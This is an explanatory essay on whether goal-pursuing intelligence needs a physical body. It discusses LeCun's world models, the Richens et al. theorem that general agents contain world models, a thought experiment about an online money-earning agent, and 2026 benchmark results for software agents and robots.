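This argument supports the feedback claim, but Sutton doesn't extend it to bodies. Asked what a machine that learns from experience would look like, he said it could be a robot but could also "live entirely on the internet", where it might route packets of data and improve over time. He likes to say, much as Brooks might, that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But squirrels impress him because they learn by trying things, which a program can also do.

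### LeCun's case for predicting consequences

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that process images, left Meta to start AMI Labs. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs wants to build models that learn from camera images and other sensor data. According to the company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), much of this data is unpredictable, so its models predict abstract summaries instead of every detail, as V-JEPA 2 from LeCun's time at Meta does.

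LeCun restated his case in Seoul in October 2026, saying that any system that acts in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He thinks language models do well at coding and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, and that most of the real world is much less predictable. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

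Watching doesn't require a body. A camera on a shelf could record most of what LeCun's child sees, and Vong and colleagues' model learned some words from one child's video though it couldn't touch anything. LeCun's requirement that an agent predict the results of its actions is also a requirement for information, and he explicitly applies it to software. The robots and cars show that machines lack physical skill, which matters a great deal for putting a mug in the sink but much less for ordering one. The comparison with a teenager is also a little unfair, because someone who learns to drive in an afternoon has already spent years learning how things move.

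People disagree partly because they use the term "world model" to mean different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for models that predict how a situation will change, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. LeCun wants a component that an agent can consult while it imagines different actions. When Patel told Sutton that language models have very good world models, he seems to have meant something looser, such as broad knowledge of how things work.

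### What an agent with many goals must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one kind of agent must have a world model, which they define as an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, for every combination of the three. An agent has such a model if someone could work out these probabilities from its choices, even if the model isn't a separate part of the agent.

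The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and that the agent can see the complete state. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that could permanently break a china mug, so the example below uses a plastic one.

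The agent receives a goal and a history of what has happened so far, and picks an action without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence could be cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned or what it is made of.

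Given all this, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a nudge tips the plastic mug over 80% of the time, and the agent does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent. The estimate of the tipping probability could be off by up to 0.2 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, but by at most 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals have enough sub-goals, because its success rate relative to the best agent's, 1 − δ, only has to be greater than zero.

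The proof works by offering the agent bets, each a choice between two goals. Both goals involve nudging the mug ten times and standing it up again after each fall. The first succeeds if the mug falls at most *r* times, and the second if it falls more than *r* times. Richens and colleagues construct the goals so that the agent's actions reveal which one it is pursuing.

When *r* is 7, the first goal has a 32% chance of success and the second has 68%, so an ideal agent pursues the second. When *r* is 8, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it switches to the first. Someone who knew nothing about the mug could infer from this switch that the probability of a fall is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred nudges, the range would be about one percentage point wide. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state, action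 and outcome produces the whole model.

A second theorem shows why long goals matter. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action can do so optimally without encoding any of these probabilities. To keep the mug upright for the next second, it only has to rank leaving the mug alone above nudging it, without estimating how often a nudge tips it over. The first theorem also guarantees nothing for goals with a single sub-goal, such as reaching one address, so the taxi networks that gave good directions while implying impossible streets don't contradict it.

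Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents with less general abilities.

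### Why the theorem doesn't require a body

The theorem's states could be positions of a mug or files on a server. The environment in the experiment was a table of probabilities, and the agents learned about it from recordings of random actions.

The result therefore supports the information claim, because an agent that succeeds at many long goals must have acquired accurate information about what actions do. It is much weaker evidence about feedback, because the agent could have got that information from recordings of others' actions. The result also assumes that the agent perceives the current state correctly, and explaining how a system does so is a large part of the grounding problem.

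Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's idea that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model. The theorem rules out an agent that can reach a wide range of distant goals while encoding nothing about how its world works. But it doesn't apply to the robots Tom and Jerry, which had one routine and no goals that anyone could set. Richens and colleagues also say they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Brooks could accept such a model and still deny that a robot needs to consult a description of the world before it moves.

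The result gives LeCun some support. Richens and colleagues think it favours designs with an explicit model, since an agent has to learn one anyway. But the theorem would also apply to a language model that became good enough at a broad enough range of goals. Sutton would then have to concede that the system had a model of its environment, even if it had learned everything from text.

### An agent that earns money online

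Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They define embodiment as being present in physical space, so a simulated robot arm isn't embodied. They define grounding as tying symbols to things outside the symbols, in a way that fits how those things behave. They consider an agent intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.

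They argue that three of the four need grounding, but that none requires the agent to have a place in physical space. Motivation requires the agent to rank some situations above others, and symbols alone provide no ranking, so the values have to come from outside. Prediction doesn't need grounding, in their view, as language models demonstrate. An agent learns about cause and effect by acting and seeing what changes, and it learns from experience by using those results to reach better situations.

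Some biologists and philosophers connect intelligence with the struggle to stay alive, which seems to require an organism. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is one long and difficult goal in a complicated environment, and that a digital goal could play the same role if it were hard enough.

In their thought experiment, an advanced language model runs on a server and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can write files to use as memory, build its own tools and browse the internet. It might sell code fixes, process data for customers or charge for access to a small program, then expand whichever earns the most. A person follows the model's instructions to transfer money, complete identity checks and get past websites that block bots, but every idea has to come from the model.

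Most of what this person contributes is legal standing, since banks and websites want to deal with a human being. Very little of it depends on having hands, which weakens the objection that the person is the agent's body. A company director who never leaves her desk also gets things done through other people. The objection would be much stronger if the goal were to make a cup of tea, because the person would do all the seeing and gripping, and the agent would know about the kettle only from what they reported.

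The thought experiment also assumes that computing power and energy are free. This removes the pressure to secure the resources needed to keep running, which matters most to those who tie intelligence to survival. An agent without a body could still face that pressure if it had to pay for its own server out of its earnings, because it could lose the server if it earned too little.

A third difficulty is that the physical world contains far more detail than any digital environment. Ma and Narayanan answer that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal if they are frequent enough, and that people's senses have limited resolution. This shows that a computer could store everything a fingertip feels, but Brooks later complained that nobody has recordings of touch. Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies. They also concede that a body may be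 the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, but they deny that intelligence requires such intuition.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a body. If a body is anything through which a system senses and acts, then a web browser is a body, and the claim that systems that pursue goals need a body adds nothing to the claim that they need feedback. The claim about bodies is interesting only if "body" means a physical body, in which case software agents are a fair test of it.

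### Software agents and robots in 2026

Agents without bodies are so far well ahead of those with bodies, although Ma and Narayanan expected systems with bodies to come first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, about two working days for a skilled person. METR considers its tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

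This is strong evidence that an agent can pursue a fairly long goal without a body, at least when the goal lies inside a computer. It also fits the information claim, because these models have learned from a huge amount of code written by people. Coding agents usually also get feedback, since they can run a program and read the error messages. METR's figures don't show how much this feedback contributes. Measuring that would require giving the same model the same tasks without letting it run any code.

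ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, is a better test of the feedback claim. Players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things and seeing what happens. People can solve all the games, but no AI model reached 1% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, the material it can draw on while it works. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore have been in keeping track of what had already happened.

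Nobody could do well at such games without feedback, but a model can use that feedback without any change to its weights, by working from the record of its earlier moves. For tasks that last a few hours, this weakens Sutton's argument about fixed weights. It doesn't settle whether an agent could work this way for a year, which is closer to what he has in mind. LeCun could also rightly object that small games are much tidier than a kitchen, because they have a limited number of states and rules that stay the same, like the theorem's environments.

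Robots have a harder time with everyday objects. The best model in the RoboLab simulation completed fewer than a third of its attempts, and even π0.7 failed at a fair share of new tasks in its developer's own tests. These results aren't directly comparable with METR's, because robot models are fairly small and have learned from far less data, and because a robot can understand its task perfectly and still drop an object. But the results show that having a body isn't enough to make a system generally capable.

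Practice with real objects made robots better at jobs such as driving a small screw, which supports the feedback claim for physical skills. There is less support for Brooks on whose body the information has to come from. π0.7 folded a shirt with two heavy industrial arms after learning to fold mostly on a smaller robot, and a few minutes of video of people seemed to help DreamZero with tasks such as ironing.

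Better evidence that pursuing goals requires a body would be a limit on what software agents can do that disappears when they learn through a body. Researchers could look for such a limit by training two models on equal amounts of data, including one model's own experience as a robot in its share, and comparing them on tasks that involve no physical objects. If the robot experience made that model much better at planning a budget or running a business online, that would support Brooks's view. If it helped only with physical tasks, such as handling mugs and shirts, the body would be one more source of information, needed for goals that involve handling things.
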